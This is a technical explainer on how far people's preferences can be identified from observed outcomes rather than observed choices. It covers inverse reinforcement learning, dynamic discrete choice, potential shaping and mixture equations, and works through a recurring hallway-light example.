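# What observed outcomes reveal about human preferences

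## What does it mean to infer preferences from outcomes alone?

Economists and computer scientists have spent decades trying to work out what people want from what they do. Economists call this work dynamic discrete choice, and computer scientists call it inverse reinforcement learning, the search for goals that would explain someone's behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how the two fields started separately and arrived at much the same mathematics. Both normally begin with a record of choices, such as a particular driver turning left at a particular junction.

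Inferring preferences is harder when the learner sees only the states people reach, but not what they chose or meant to do. Records of these states are called *outcome data*. They may be enough to determine some features of people's preferences and to narrow others to a range. Other features may be impossible to distinguish from the effects of the environment.

Summarising people's behaviour is easier than inferring their preferences, but the summary tends to fail when circumstances change. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars and has hardly varied it, so past data are a poor guide to what a cut would do. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the existing tax, then computed how they would behave under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol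 would make most citizens better off, increase revenue and cut emissions.

### Preference, intention, choice and outcome

A hallway light is on when a resident gets up. The resident would rather have the hallway dark during the day, which is a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that someone ranks one thing above another. The night before, the resident resolved to turn the light off before leaving, which is an intention. Pressing the switch or walking past it in the morning is the choice. The outcome is whether the light is off or on at eight o'clock.

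A preference, an intention, an action and an outcome can easily occur without one another. The resident may prefer a dark hallway and not bother to act, or press the switch out of habit with no plan. The light may also go off because a timer cut the power while the resident was in the shower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes an intention for the future (to turn the light off tomorrow), the intention with which someone acts (pressing the switch to save electricity), and doing something intentionally.

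In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choice, which would have removed the gap between the two by definition. Most economists have not gone that far. Even under that definition, outcome data would fall short, because an outcome, such as a dark hallway, is not itself a choice.

### The vocabulary of choice over time

Both fields describe behaviour with a Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as the light being on, and an *action* is something the person can do in it. The *transition law*, also called the dynamics, gives the probability of each next state given the present state and action. A *policy* gives the probability that the person takes each action in each state. The *reward* represents what the person wants by assigning a number to each state, or to each pair of state and action.

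People also care about later consequences, usually somewhat less than about immediate ones. *Discounting* represents this by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by β^t, where β is between 0 and 1. At β = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as it would now. The value of an action, written Q(s,a), is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards expected to follow.

A perfect maximiser would take the action with the highest Q every time. Real people in what looks like the same situation do different things, and a model with no room for that fails on the first such pair. The usual repair is *softmax choice*, which economists know as the logit model:

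π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

Here π is the policy, the sum runs over all available actions a′, and σ sets the amount of noise. With two actions, only the gap between their values matters. A gap of zero gives each action a 50% chance, a gap of one σ gives the better action 73%, and a gap of two σ gives it 88%. As σ shrinks towards zero, the person becomes a perfect maximiser.

The source of the noise is a matter of interpretation. Economists usually attribute it to passing tastes that the observer cannot see (this morning the resident has a bag in each hand). Machine learning researchers often assume instead that the person randomises on purpose, as if varied behaviour were worth something in itself. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that with matching noise scales the two accounts imply the same policy and the same distribution of records, so no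 quantity of such records could favour either. Rawat and Rust find the economists' reading more natural on grounds of plausibility, because it is unclear why anyone would care how random their own policy is.

Inferring preferences from outcomes relies on assumptions that some researchers reject. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects that AI researchers often take for granted that people approximately maximise expected utility, that a reward function can represent their preferences, and that preferences adequately represent their values. Most results on what data can reveal are derived under the first two assumptions, so they describe the limits that remain even if those assumptions are correct.

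### What it means to identify something

The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave the underlying problem its standard form in *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949). He split inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to the probability distribution behind them, and the second goes from that distribution to the behaviour that produced it. More observations help only with the first step, so Koopmans isolated the second by assuming an unlimited number of observations.

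The leading example was a market in which each period's price and quantity mark the point where a demand line crosses a supply line, and both lines shift for unobserved reasons. Lines with any two slopes, drawn through every observed point, explain the data as well as the true lines do. Koopmans imagined a prankster who knows the true equations, combines two thirds of the demand equation with one third of the supply equation, and presents the mixture as the demand equation. If the mixture keeps the expected signs, no statistical analysis of any number of observations can detect the substitution.

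*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) defines identification in terms general enough to apply to preferences. Two values of an unknown are *observationally equivalent* if, under the model's assumptions, both are compatible with the same unlimited data of a given kind. The unknown is *identified* if no two different values are ever observationally equivalent. The *identified set* contains every value that fits the unlimited data and the assumptions. The unknown is *partially identified* if this set contains more than one value but not every possible value. Lewbel adds that identification always needs a model, even in a randomised experiment, so a claim that data identify a preference is incomplete without the model's assumptions.

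More data would not solve this problem. Suppose the hallway is dark on 60% of mornings. If the mornings are independent, observing thirty of them gives an estimate of that share with a standard error of about nine percentage points, and observing three thousand brings the error below one point. The extra mornings would still not show whether the resident or the timer turned the light off. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences*, Manski (1992) explained that larger samples sharpen the inferences researchers already make, but new kinds of inference require either new knowledge of the population or a new way of sampling it. Manski also stressed that data may bound a number even when they cannot determine it, and recommended asking first what the data show without assumptions and then what each assumption adds.

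### Four grades of data

How much is identifiable depends heavily on what the records contain. Four grades matter here, from richest to poorest.

| Grade | What the record holds | In the hallway |
|---|---|---|
| States with actions | Each situation, what the person did, and what came next | A log of the light and of every press of the switch |
| Linked sequences of states | The same person or place over time, actions missing | A camera on the light, with the switch out of view |
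| Unlinked snapshots | Many people at one or more dates, with no way to match them up | One glance into each of ten thousand hallways, different ones each day |
| One state | A single situation at a single moment | One glance into one hallway |

Each grade omits some information contained in the one above it, so under the same assumptions an observer can never infer more from a lower grade than from a higher one. Without the actions, an observer cannot tell who or what caused a change. Deleting the links hides the changes too. If 60% of hallways are dark today and 60% tomorrow, the same ones may be dark both times, or many may have gone dark while as many others were lit. A single state is not enough to calculate even a frequency.

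Both fields usually work with records of states and actions, and these records can be very large. Rawat and Rust report that a team working with Google Maps data learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, and that the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Most records contain less information. Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, note that the vast majority of online video has no action labels. They train a model to infer a stand-in for the missing action from the frames before and after it, and warn that on ordinary footage it may pick up noise from the environment, such as leaves moving on a tree. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) points out that scale alone does not specify what the inferred variable represents. This is Koopmans's second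 step again, with far more data than economists had in 1949.

AI researchers care about the lower grades both because they are abundant and because a robot arrives in a world people have already arranged. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) imagine a woman, Alice, who sends a household robot across a room and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The vase is still intact after Alice has been moving around the room for some time. Because relatively few ways of behaving would have left it intact, the robot can infer that she cares about it. The robot needs to observe only a single state, but in their small simulated worlds it already knew the transition law, which describes how actions change the world. Without it, they concede, it is hard to tell whether people brought about a given feature of the scene.

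### The hallway light

The same difficulty fits into one equation. Assume the light is always on when the resident gets up, and that it is off at eight o'clock on 60% of mornings. Let q be the probability that the resident switches it off. Let m1 be the probability that it is off at eight if the resident has switched it, which is 1 if the switch always works and nobody turns the light back on. Let m0 be the probability that it is off at eight if the resident has not touched it, which is the timer's doing. Then

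0.6 = q·m1 + (1−q)·m0

This is the simplest case of a general mixture equation that governs hidden choices. It has one known number and three unknowns.

The resident's wants enter through q. Let b be the value of a dark hallway and c the effort of switching. Switching brings b·m1 − c on average and leaving the light alone brings b·m0, so the net value of switching is

b(m1−m0) − c

Both b and c are in units of choice noise, so σ = 1. Only one morning is at stake, so discounting has no effect, and under softmax choice the net value equals log(q/(1−q)).

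Doubt about what the resident wants then comes in three layers. The first is choice against timer. Here are three accounts of the same 60%, all with a switch that always works:

| Resident switches (q) | Off without the resident (m0) | Share of dark mornings | Net value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 60% | +0.41 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 60% | −1.39 |

The net value is positive in the top row, zero in the middle row and clearly negative in the bottom row. Without further assumptions, we cannot even tell from the outcome data whether switching is worthwhile for the resident. Finding how tightly different assumptions bound the answer requires a separate calculation.

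A second ambiguity, between b and c, would remain even if a camera recorded every press of the switch. Suppose the bottom row is correct. The resident may not mind a dark hallway and find switching a nuisance (b = 0, c = 1.39), or may mind it a fair amount and find switching a bigger nuisance (b = 2, c = 2.39). Both give q = 0.2. Their behavior differs if someone removes the timer, so that m0 falls to zero. The resident who doesn't mind the dark still switches on the light 20% of the time, while the other now has more to gain from acting and does so on about 40% of mornings.

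That 40% assumes the resident notices that the timer is gone, which raises the third layer, separating wants from beliefs. People act on the probabilities they believe, so m1 and m0 in the net value should strictly be the resident's own estimates. Suppose a resident flips the switch on 60% of mornings and finds it no effort. If they think the light will stay on unless they act, b is 0.41. If they think the timer will turn it off on half the mornings anyway, the same behaviour implies a b of 0.81, which is twice the desire for a dark hallway. The record of the light is identical in both cases if the real timer is the same.

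## How much would stay unknown if every choice were observed?

Suppose a second camera covers the switch. An observer now sees every press and every time the resident walks past, for as many days as they like, and also knows exactly how the switch and the timer work. Even this observer can't recover everything the resident wants. Someone who sees only the light can't recover anything that this observer can't.

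Engineers encountered this problem before economists or computer scientists did. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) that Rudolf Kalman asked in 1964 whether someone who watches an optimal controller, such as an autopilot, can work out the cost function it minimises. They add that if the controller never makes a mistake, an observer can infer very little about its reward.

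A constant reward is the simplest obstacle, because if every action in every state is worth the same, all behaviour is optimal. The hypothesis that a resident wants nothing therefore fits every possible recording. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the whole set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal and calls its size "degeneracy". Ruling out the constant reward barely shrinks the set. In an example adapted from Cao and colleagues, an observer assigns the same positive reward to whatever action the person takes in each state and zero to every other action. The person then earns the most possible at every step, so their behaviour is again optimal.

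Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from its rivals. A computer can find that reward quickly, but the preference for it comes from a rule of thumb, and the recording contains no evidence for it over the other candidate rewards.

### One free number per state

Mistakes help an observer infer preferences. Under softmax choice, an indifferent resident presses the switch half the time, so a resident who presses it on 60% of mornings can't be indifferent. The rarer the mistakes, the stronger the preference. A perfect maximiser's choices don't reveal this strength, because it takes the better action every time, whether that action is slightly better or far better.

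Cao and colleagues worked out exactly what remains open under softmax choice. Write f(s,a) for the reward, and V(s) for the value of being in state s just before choosing. For a softmax chooser V is a smoothed version of the largest Q:

V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

The bottom line of the softmax formula is then exp(V(s)/σ), and taking logarithms gives

σ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Since Q(s,a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever the person ends up, f(s,a) + β E[V(next)], the reward must be

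f(s,a) = σ log π(a|s) + V(s) − β E[V(next)]

The observer knows the policy π and can compute the expectation from the transition law. Suppose they also know σ and β. They still don't know V, and Cao and colleagues proved that any function v can stand in for it. To see why, choose any v and define f by the last formula. Then f(s,a) + β E[v(next)] equals σ log π(a|s) + v(s). Substituting this into the smoothed maximum gives v(s) + σ log Σ π(a|s), and the second term is zero because the probabilities sum to one. So v is the value function for that reward, and the softmax formula returns the observed policy exactly.

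With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy supplies n(k−1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves n free numbers, the values v(s), one per state. If a person faces 100 situations with five options in each, even an unlimited record of their choices supplies only 400 independent numbers to determine 500 rewards. One of the 100 free numbers is harmless, because raising v by the same amount everywhere only adds a constant to all the rewards, but the other 99 change the rewards relative to one another.

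### Two residents with the same habits

The hallway without its timer is a concrete example. The light is either dark or lit, and at each step the resident can *stay* (leave the switch alone) or *move* (press the switch, which always flips the light). The resident presses half the time in both states. We set σ = 1 and β = 0.9. The logarithm of 0.5 is −0.69.

Two choices of v, with the value of a dark hallway given first, produce these rewards:

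| State and action | Reward if v = (0, 0) | Reward if v = (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Dark, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| Dark, move | −0.69 | 9.31 |
| Lit, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Lit, move | −0.69 | −9.69 |

The bottom right entry, for instance, is −0.69 + 0 − 0.9 × 10.

The first resident is indifferent to everything. The second would give up ten units to find the hallway dark instead of lit. When it is lit, this resident finds pressing the switch nine units worse than walking past, which exactly cancels the discounted value of the darkness that pressing brings. When it is dark, pressing is nine units better than walking past, which exactly makes up for losing the darkness. Both residents press half the time, and no one could use a recording of the light and the switch to tell them apart.

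An observer may reasonably think the second resident is strange, but that judgement comes from what the observer already believes about people.

### When people care only about states

The second resident is strange because of how they feel about pressing. Suppose the observer assumes that the resident cares only whether the hallway is dark, and neither likes nor dislikes pressing (in the earlier notation, c = 0). Staying and moving must then earn the same reward in each state. With a 50/50 policy the logarithms are equal too, so by the formula, the expected value of the next state must be the same whether the resident stays or moves. That means v is the same for dark and lit, and the reward is constant, so under this assumption only indifference can explain the habit.

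Other habits are more informative. Suppose a resident leaves a dark hallway alone 80% of the time and presses the switch 80% of the time when the hallway is lit. The logarithm of 0.8/0.2 is 1.39, and this must equal 0.9 times the gap in v, so the gap is 1.54. In this hallway, that is also how much more a dark step is worth than a lit one, so the resident's choices identify the strength of the want.

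The assumption can also fail. If the resident left a dark hallway alone 80% of the time but pressed the switch in a lit one only 60% of the time, the first habit would imply a gap of 1.54 and the second a gap of 0.45. No reward that depends on the light alone could produce both. For the general case, Cao and colleagues pick a reference action a₀ and show that a reward on states alone exists only if a single function v satisfies

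σ [log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)] = β (E[v(next) | s,a] − E[v(next) | s,a₀])

for every state and action. This usually gives many more equations than unknowns, so most policies would fail the test. Passing it proves less. The second resident, whose rewards depend heavily on pressing, passes it and comes out as indifferent.

If such a reward exists, it is unique up to a constant on the condition that only constant functions v have, in each state, the same expected next value under every action. The condition fails if mornings and evenings alternate regardless of what a person does. Adding one unit to the reward of every morning and subtracting 1/β, or 1.11, from the reward of every evening then leaves the person's behavior unchanged, because each morning's gain cancels the discounted loss that evening. No record could therefore show whether they enjoy mornings more.

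For worlds in which each action has only one possible result, Cao and colleagues express this as a condition on how the states are connected. Two states are linked if the person can reach either one in a single step from some state. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when chains of these links join all the states. The person doesn't have to choose directly between any particular pair, as long as a chain of possible choices connects them.

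Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a popular method, is meant to learn this separation of wants from values. It trains a classifier to tell a person's behaviour from a program's imitation of it, and builds the classifier's score from a reward part and a value part. Kang shows that even perfect training recovers only the logarithm of the policy, which the observer could have calculated directly. Recovering the reward also requires that wants depend only on states, that the result of each action is certain, that the states are linked and covered by the data, and that training reaches an exact solution. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

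### Potential shaping and redistributed rewards

The second resident's rewards minus the first's are 1, 10, 0 and −9, from top to bottom of the table. These differences are an example of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It assigns every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds β Φ(next) − Φ(now) to the reward. Here β is 0.9, and Φ is −10 for dark and 0 for lit.

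Kang gives a short proof that shaping can't change a softmax chooser's behaviour. Shaping changes the Q-values of all actions in a state by the same amount, and softmax choice depends only on the differences between those values. Conversely, if two rewards on states and actions give a softmax chooser the same policy in the same environment, they differ by the expected value of a shaping term.

When the shaping terms are added up over a whole future, the discounted potentials cancel from one step to the next, leaving only −Φ(start). Shaping therefore changes the value of every plan that begins in a given state by the same amount. From the recording, an observer can learn how the resident ranks plans that start in a lit hallway and how they rank plans that start in a dark one. But an observer who wants to know which states people prefer still can't tell whether the resident would rather start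 in the dark or in the light.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) allows a reward to depend on the next state as well as on the present state and the action. This brings in a second ambiguity, called S′-redistribution. Moving reward between the possible results of an action doesn't change behaviour as long as the action's expected reward stays the same. Suppose the switch works only half the time. One resident values the result, and gets two units of satisfaction when a press darkens the hallway and none when it fails. Another values the act of pressing, and gets one unit whatever happens. A press brings each of them one unit on average, so their behaviour is identical.

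Skalse and colleagues prove that for softmax choosers, these two changes, alone or combined, account for all the ambiguity about rewards that remains once the policy is known. Recordings of choices leave slightly more ambiguity, because they can't show what a person would do in a state that nobody reaches. The rewards in those states could take any value.

For a perfect maximiser, the set of rewards that fit the behaviour is much larger. The observer can choose any new value function, give the best actions just enough reward to produce it, and give every other action any smaller amount. The behaviour therefore reveals only which actions are best. A resident who never makes mistakes would reveal far less than one who sometimes presses the switch by mistake, provided the observer is right about how mistakes happen. The observer also needs to know this to find the scale of the reward. Doubling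 every reward and σ together leaves behaviour unchanged, so an observer who doesn't know σ can only measure wants in units of σ.

### Why outcome data inherit the ambiguity

Everything so far assumed that the observer sees the actions. Skalse and colleagues provide an argument that extends this to outcome data. If one kind of data can be calculated from another, two rewards that give identical original data must also give identical calculated data, because the calculation starts from the same input.

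The movements of the light can be calculated in this way. The chance that the light goes from state s to a particular next state is

Σ π(a|s) · P(next | s,a)

where the sum runs over the actions and P is the transition law. The two 50/50 residents share a policy and a switch, so they also share every probability in this sum. In both houses the light behaves like a coin tossed at every step. Someone who takes unlinked snapshots of many such hallways finds half of them dark in either case.

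Outcome data are therefore at least as ambiguous as a complete record of choices. The ambiguities from free values for every state, potential shaping and redistributed rewards all remain, whatever statistical method the observer uses and however many hallways they watch. If an observer who knows the transition law, including how the switch works, can't tell two residents apart, neither can an observer who doesn't know it. This argument sets only a minimum for the ambiguity. Different policies may also produce the same outcomes, which adds to it.

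### How economists fill the gap

Economists had reached much the same result two decades earlier. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) credit John Rust with showing in 1994 that choices over time don't identify preferences in general, and then work out exactly how much more an economist has to assume. Their basic model has two periods and assumes that people correctly judge the probabilities of what will follow each choice. To recover the remaining preferences, an economist has to fix three things in advance: the discount factor, the distribution of passing tastes, and how much people value one reference option, both now and in the future. Exactly one set of preferences then fits the data, but a different set would fit equally well if the economist had fixed these things differently.

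The discount factor is on that list because even complete records don't show how much people care about the future. Magnac and Thesmar attribute the proof to Manski. The reward formula gives a short version of the proof. If v is zero everywhere, the discounted term vanishes and the reward is σ log π(a|s), which reproduces the policy for any β, including zero. Rawat and Rust use the same formula to show how easy a perfect fit is, since it only restates the observed behaviour as a preference. Cao and colleagues note that many inverse reinforcement learning methods in effect make the same choice of v and treat people as if they cared only about immediate rewards.

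Magnac and Thesmar also found that, even when the payoff of the reference option is unknown, the data identify the difference in value between two particular plans if an economist knows the discount factor and the distribution of tastes. One plan is to take some action now and the reference option next time, and the other is to take the reference option both times, with free choice afterwards in either case. Suppose the reference option is leaving the switch alone and the hallway starts dark. The indifferent resident values both plans at −1.32, and the other resident values both at 8.68, so the difference is zero whichever resident lives there.

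Economists often assume they know the reward of one action, called the anchor, in every state. In Kang's example, Rust's well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacement, because the analyst puts the cost of a new engine into the model. The anchor's reward and the probability of choosing the anchor determine V, and V determines all the other rewards.

Researchers disagree about how much this assumes. Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because the model can still fit any policy. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". They warn that if the anchor is wrong, the model still fits perfectly, but the rewards are wrong and its predictions of what people would do if circumstances changed may be wrong too.

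The hallway example supports Rawat and Rust. Suppose the second resident lives there, and an analyst sets the reward for leaving the switch alone to zero in both states. The calculation gives V = 6.93 in both states and a reward of zero for everything, so the analyst concludes that the resident is indifferent. The true rewards for leaving the switch alone are 0.31 in the dark and −0.69 in the light. This one-unit difference, repeated at every step and discounted at 0.9, adds up to ten. By setting both rewards to zero, the analyst misses the resident's entire preference for a dark hallway.

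### Watching the same person in a second environment

Observing the person in different circumstances can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose the switch wears out and now works only half the time. The observer can then tell the two residents apart, which even an endless recording in the original hallway would not allow. The indifferent resident still presses the switch half the time. The other resident's rewards no longer balance, because pressing carries the same reward or penalty as before but changes the light only half as often. Solving the same equations for the new switch shows that this resident now presses on 69% of occasions when the hallway is dark and on 31% when it is lit.

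Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the observer sees softmax choosers with the same reward in two environments that have different transition laws or discount factors. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward is consistent with both policies, up to a constant. Any wrong reward that fits both policies must differ from the true one by v(s) − β E[v(next)] in the first environment and by a similar expression, possibly with another function in place of v, in the second. The environments differ enough if these expressions can agree for every state and action only when one of the two functions is constant. The wrong reward then differs from the true one only by a constant.

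In the hallway, leaving the light alone has the same effect before and after the switch wears out, so the two functions must be equal. Pressing the switch has a different effect, so they must also be constant. The argument would fail if there were a second light with its own switch and only the first switch wore out. A potential that depends only on the second light has the same effect in both environments, so the observer would learn nothing new about it.

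A change in patience can also distinguish the two residents. If β falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the second resident gives less weight to future darkness and more to how pleasant or unpleasant pressing is in the moment. That resident then presses on 98% of occasions when the hallway is dark and 2% when it is lit, while the indifferent resident still presses on 50%.

A known end date can help identify rewards even if nothing else changes. Suppose the resident moves out on Friday and doesn't care what happens to the light afterwards. Only immediate rewards count on the last day, so the second resident almost always presses in the dark and almost never in the light. The day before, the resident also takes the last day into account, and the difference in behaviour between the two days shows how much better it is to start the last day in the dark. Cao and colleagues, extending work by Kim and co-workers,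 show that observing behaviour up to a known end date identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the available actions lead to sufficiently varied futures.

Skalse and colleagues similarly suggest collecting data from several environments. They compared several sources of information about rewards, including demonstrations and people's rankings of possible courses of events, and found that most leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed. Combining sources within one environment may therefore add little.

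The theorem is hard to apply in practice. It assumes that people want the same things in both environments, and Rawat and Rust describe experiments that change people's surroundings as a "luxury". Small changes also reveal little. If the worn switch still worked 99% of the time, the second resident would press it in a dark hallway on 50.2% of occasions instead of 50%, and detecting the difference would take around 200,000 observations. The result is also weaker without softmax noise. Cao and colleagues cite earlier work in which observers needed several carefully chosen environments and could recover rewards only up to a constant and a scale, even when the rewards depended on states alone.

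The theorem also assumes that people discount by the same factor at every step. Behavioural research suggests that most of us don't. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that the observed choices of people who don't generally fail to determine even which policy would be best for them.

### Choosing which environments to use

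If each observation is hard to obtain, it matters which situations an observer chooses. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a learner choose the environment for its next demonstration. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration.

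For each environment, the method calculates how strongly behaviour would respond to each possible change in the reward. If a change, such as potential shaping, would not affect behaviour, no number of demonstrations in that environment can reveal it. The learner first cycles through all the environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment that would add the most to its existing information about the reward.

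They take the best policy for the learned reward, try it in each environment, and measure success by how far it falls short of the best possible result in the worst case. They guarantee that, after the initial round, this shortfall shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments. A further error may remain in environments outside the set, and more demonstrations can't reduce it because it comes from features of the reward that none of the available environments reveals.

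In one experiment they generated small random worlds with 20 states and five actions, gave the learner ten versions with different transition laws, and allowed 100 demonstrations. They then tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new versions. In some sets every version differed from the others to a similar degree, and in other sets the differences were uneven. Lower numbers are better:

| How the learner used its demonstrations | Worst shortfall (×100), even differences | Worst shortfall (×100), uneven differences |
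|---|---|---|
| All in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Most informative environment, after an initial round | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Most informative environment from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

When the environments varied evenly, nearly all the improvement came from having several of them, and choosing among them cleverly added little. Choice mattered much more when they varied unevenly, because going through the set in turn wasted demonstrations on near-duplicates. But the best learner still did far worse than it did with evenly varied environments. For someone designing such a study, a good set of environments may matter more than a good rule for choosing among them.

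In a second experiment the learner chose among 100 mazes in which the demonstrator wanted to reach one of three goals. By choosing the most informative maze from the start, it needed only 20 demonstrations to do as well as a learner that took the mazes in turn did with 100. The learner that chose its mazes often picked ones where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that it had no preference among the places it could still reach. We infer indifference from the 50/50 resident in much the same way when wants concern only the light.

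All the demonstrators in these experiments were simulated softmax choosers, and the learner knew their σ and saw every action they took. Villin and colleagues show that if the learner is wrong about σ, or the demonstrator chooses less well than the model assumes, the guarantees still hold, but with an added error that grows as the demonstrator's choices get worse.

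## What is lost when the choices are hidden?

If the camera on the switch is covered, the observer sees only the light and must infer the choices from it before inferring preferences from those choices. The second inference is still subject to the ambiguities that remain even with a full record of choices.

### The mixture equation

The person always does exactly one thing, if doing nothing counts as an action. The chance of each next state is therefore the sum that already described the light's movements, with each action's probability multiplied by its chance of leading to that state:

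P(next | s) = Σ π(a|s) · P(next | s,a)

This is the *mixture equation*. An observer can measure the left side by counting how often one state follows another. The right side combines the person's choices with the environment's response to them, and the observer can't separate the two by counting. The hallway equation, 0.6 = q·m1 + (1−q)·m0, is the version with two actions and two possible next states. If the person's habits depend only on the present state, the observer can learn nothing beyond these frequencies, even from an endless sequence of states.

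### When the observer knows the transition law

Suppose an electrician has tested the hallway and found that the switch always works (m1 = 1) and that the timer does the job on half of the other mornings (m0 = 0.5). Only q is then unknown:

q = (0.6 − m0)/(m1 − m0) = (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2

The observer has worked out that the resident presses the switch on 20% of mornings without seeing any of the presses. The calculation fails only if m1 = m0, when pressing makes no difference to the light. But its accuracy depends on the electrician's figures being correct. If the electrician had wrongly put m0 at 0.4, the observer would calculate q as 0.33 and the net value of switching as −0.69 instead of −1.39.

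With more actions and more states, the mixture equation becomes a set of equations, one for each possible next state. Write the effects of each action as a column of probabilities. The equations determine the choice probabilities, whatever the person does, exactly when these columns are *linearly independent*, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. To see why, suppose two policies π and π′ produce the same record. Subtracting one mixture equation from the other gives

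Σ [π(a|s) − π′(a|s)] · P(next | s,a) = 0

for every next state. If the columns are independent, this can hold only if every difference is zero, so the two policies are the same. If the columns are dependent, some other set of weights also makes the sum zero. Each column adds up to one, so those weights must add up to zero. The observer can then add a small multiple of them to any policy that uses every action, and the result is a different policy with the same record.

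The number of independent columns cannot exceed the number of next states. An observer who sees only whether a light is on or off can therefore work out how often someone chooses each of two actions, but generally not each of three.

As a third option, the resident can now ask a forgetful housemate to press the switch, which leaves the hallway dark with probability 0.5. The switch now sticks a little, so the hallway is dark with probability 0.9 if the resident presses it. If the resident does neither, the probability is 0.1. The observer finds the hallway dark on half of all mornings.

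The resident may ask the housemate every day, or may toss a coin each morning to decide between pressing the switch and doing nothing. Both habits fit the record equally well, since 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 is also 0.5. (If the resident strictly alternated instead of tossing a coin, the hallway would be dark on 90% of odd mornings and 10% of even ones, and an observer would eventually notice.) Any habit of choosing at random each morning fits, as long as the resident is as likely to press the switch as to do nothing. Under softmax choice, the observer can conclude that the resident values those two options equally, but can conclude nothing about how much the resident likes asking the housemate.

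Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, regards this kind of failure as intrinsic to the problem, so a better method wouldn't help. Some records avoid it. If the hallway were dark on 90% of mornings, only constant pressing would fit. A more detailed record can also help. Suppose the resident only ever presses before seven, the housemate and the timer act only after seven, and the camera records when the light goes off. If the resident always asks the housemate, the light goes off after seven on 50% of mornings and never earlier. The coin-tosser's light goes off before seven on 45% of mornings and after seven on 5%. With three possible outcomes, the three columns are independent.

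Even when the columns are independent, the observer needs much more data if they are nearly dependent. If pressing raises the chance of a dark hallway only from 0.55 to 0.65, the formula for q divides by 0.1, which makes any error in the observed share of dark mornings ten times larger. With three thousand mornings of data, the observer could then estimate q only to within about nine percentage points, which is no more precise than an estimate of the share of dark mornings from just thirty.

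### Habits and single choices

An observer who works out how often someone acts may still not know when they acted. For example, the resident presses on 20% of mornings, and a timer turns the hallway light off on half of the others. The hallway is therefore dark on 60% of mornings, and for any particular dark morning, the observer can say only that there was a one in three chance that the resident pressed.

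That figure depends on the resident's habits as well as the wiring. In the same hallway, someone who presses half the time would have pressed on two thirds of the dark mornings. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) raise this problem in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* for an earlier method of imitation, in which a robot tries things out, learns which of its actions usually precede each change, and uses this to infer the expert's missing actions. In the hallway, a learner that pressed half the time during practice would infer that the resident pressed on 40% of mornings, twice the true figure.

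Yang and colleagues also measure how much an imitator loses by not seeing actions. They assume that the imitator and the expert act in the same environment, and compare their behaviour using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The mismatch in states and actions equals the mismatch in transitions between states plus the mismatch in which actions lie behind those transitions. Outcome data don't show the second mismatch. Suppose an imitator presses half the time and does nothing the other half, while the resident picks each of the three options a third of the time. The light behaves identically in both cases, so the mismatch in transitions is zero, but the mismatch in actions is 0.41 (the logarithm of 1.5).

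If only one action could have caused each transition, hiding the actions loses no information. Yang and colleagues think this is rare in practice. They give the example of a robot hand with more joints than it needs, where countless combinations of forces produce the same change of pose.

### Inferring the costs of movement without seeing the controls

An observer can sometimes infer preferences without first working out the choice probabilities. In the example of the resident with the housemate, if all three options take no effort, the value of each is b, the value of a dark hallway, times its chance of producing one. Under softmax choice, the share of dark mornings rises steadily with b, so each share corresponds to exactly one b. A share of 50% means that b is 0, and 60% means that it is about 0.96. The three columns are still dependent, but assuming that the resident cares only about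 darkness rules out most of the habits that would produce the same share. For example, such a resident has no reason to ask the housemate every day.

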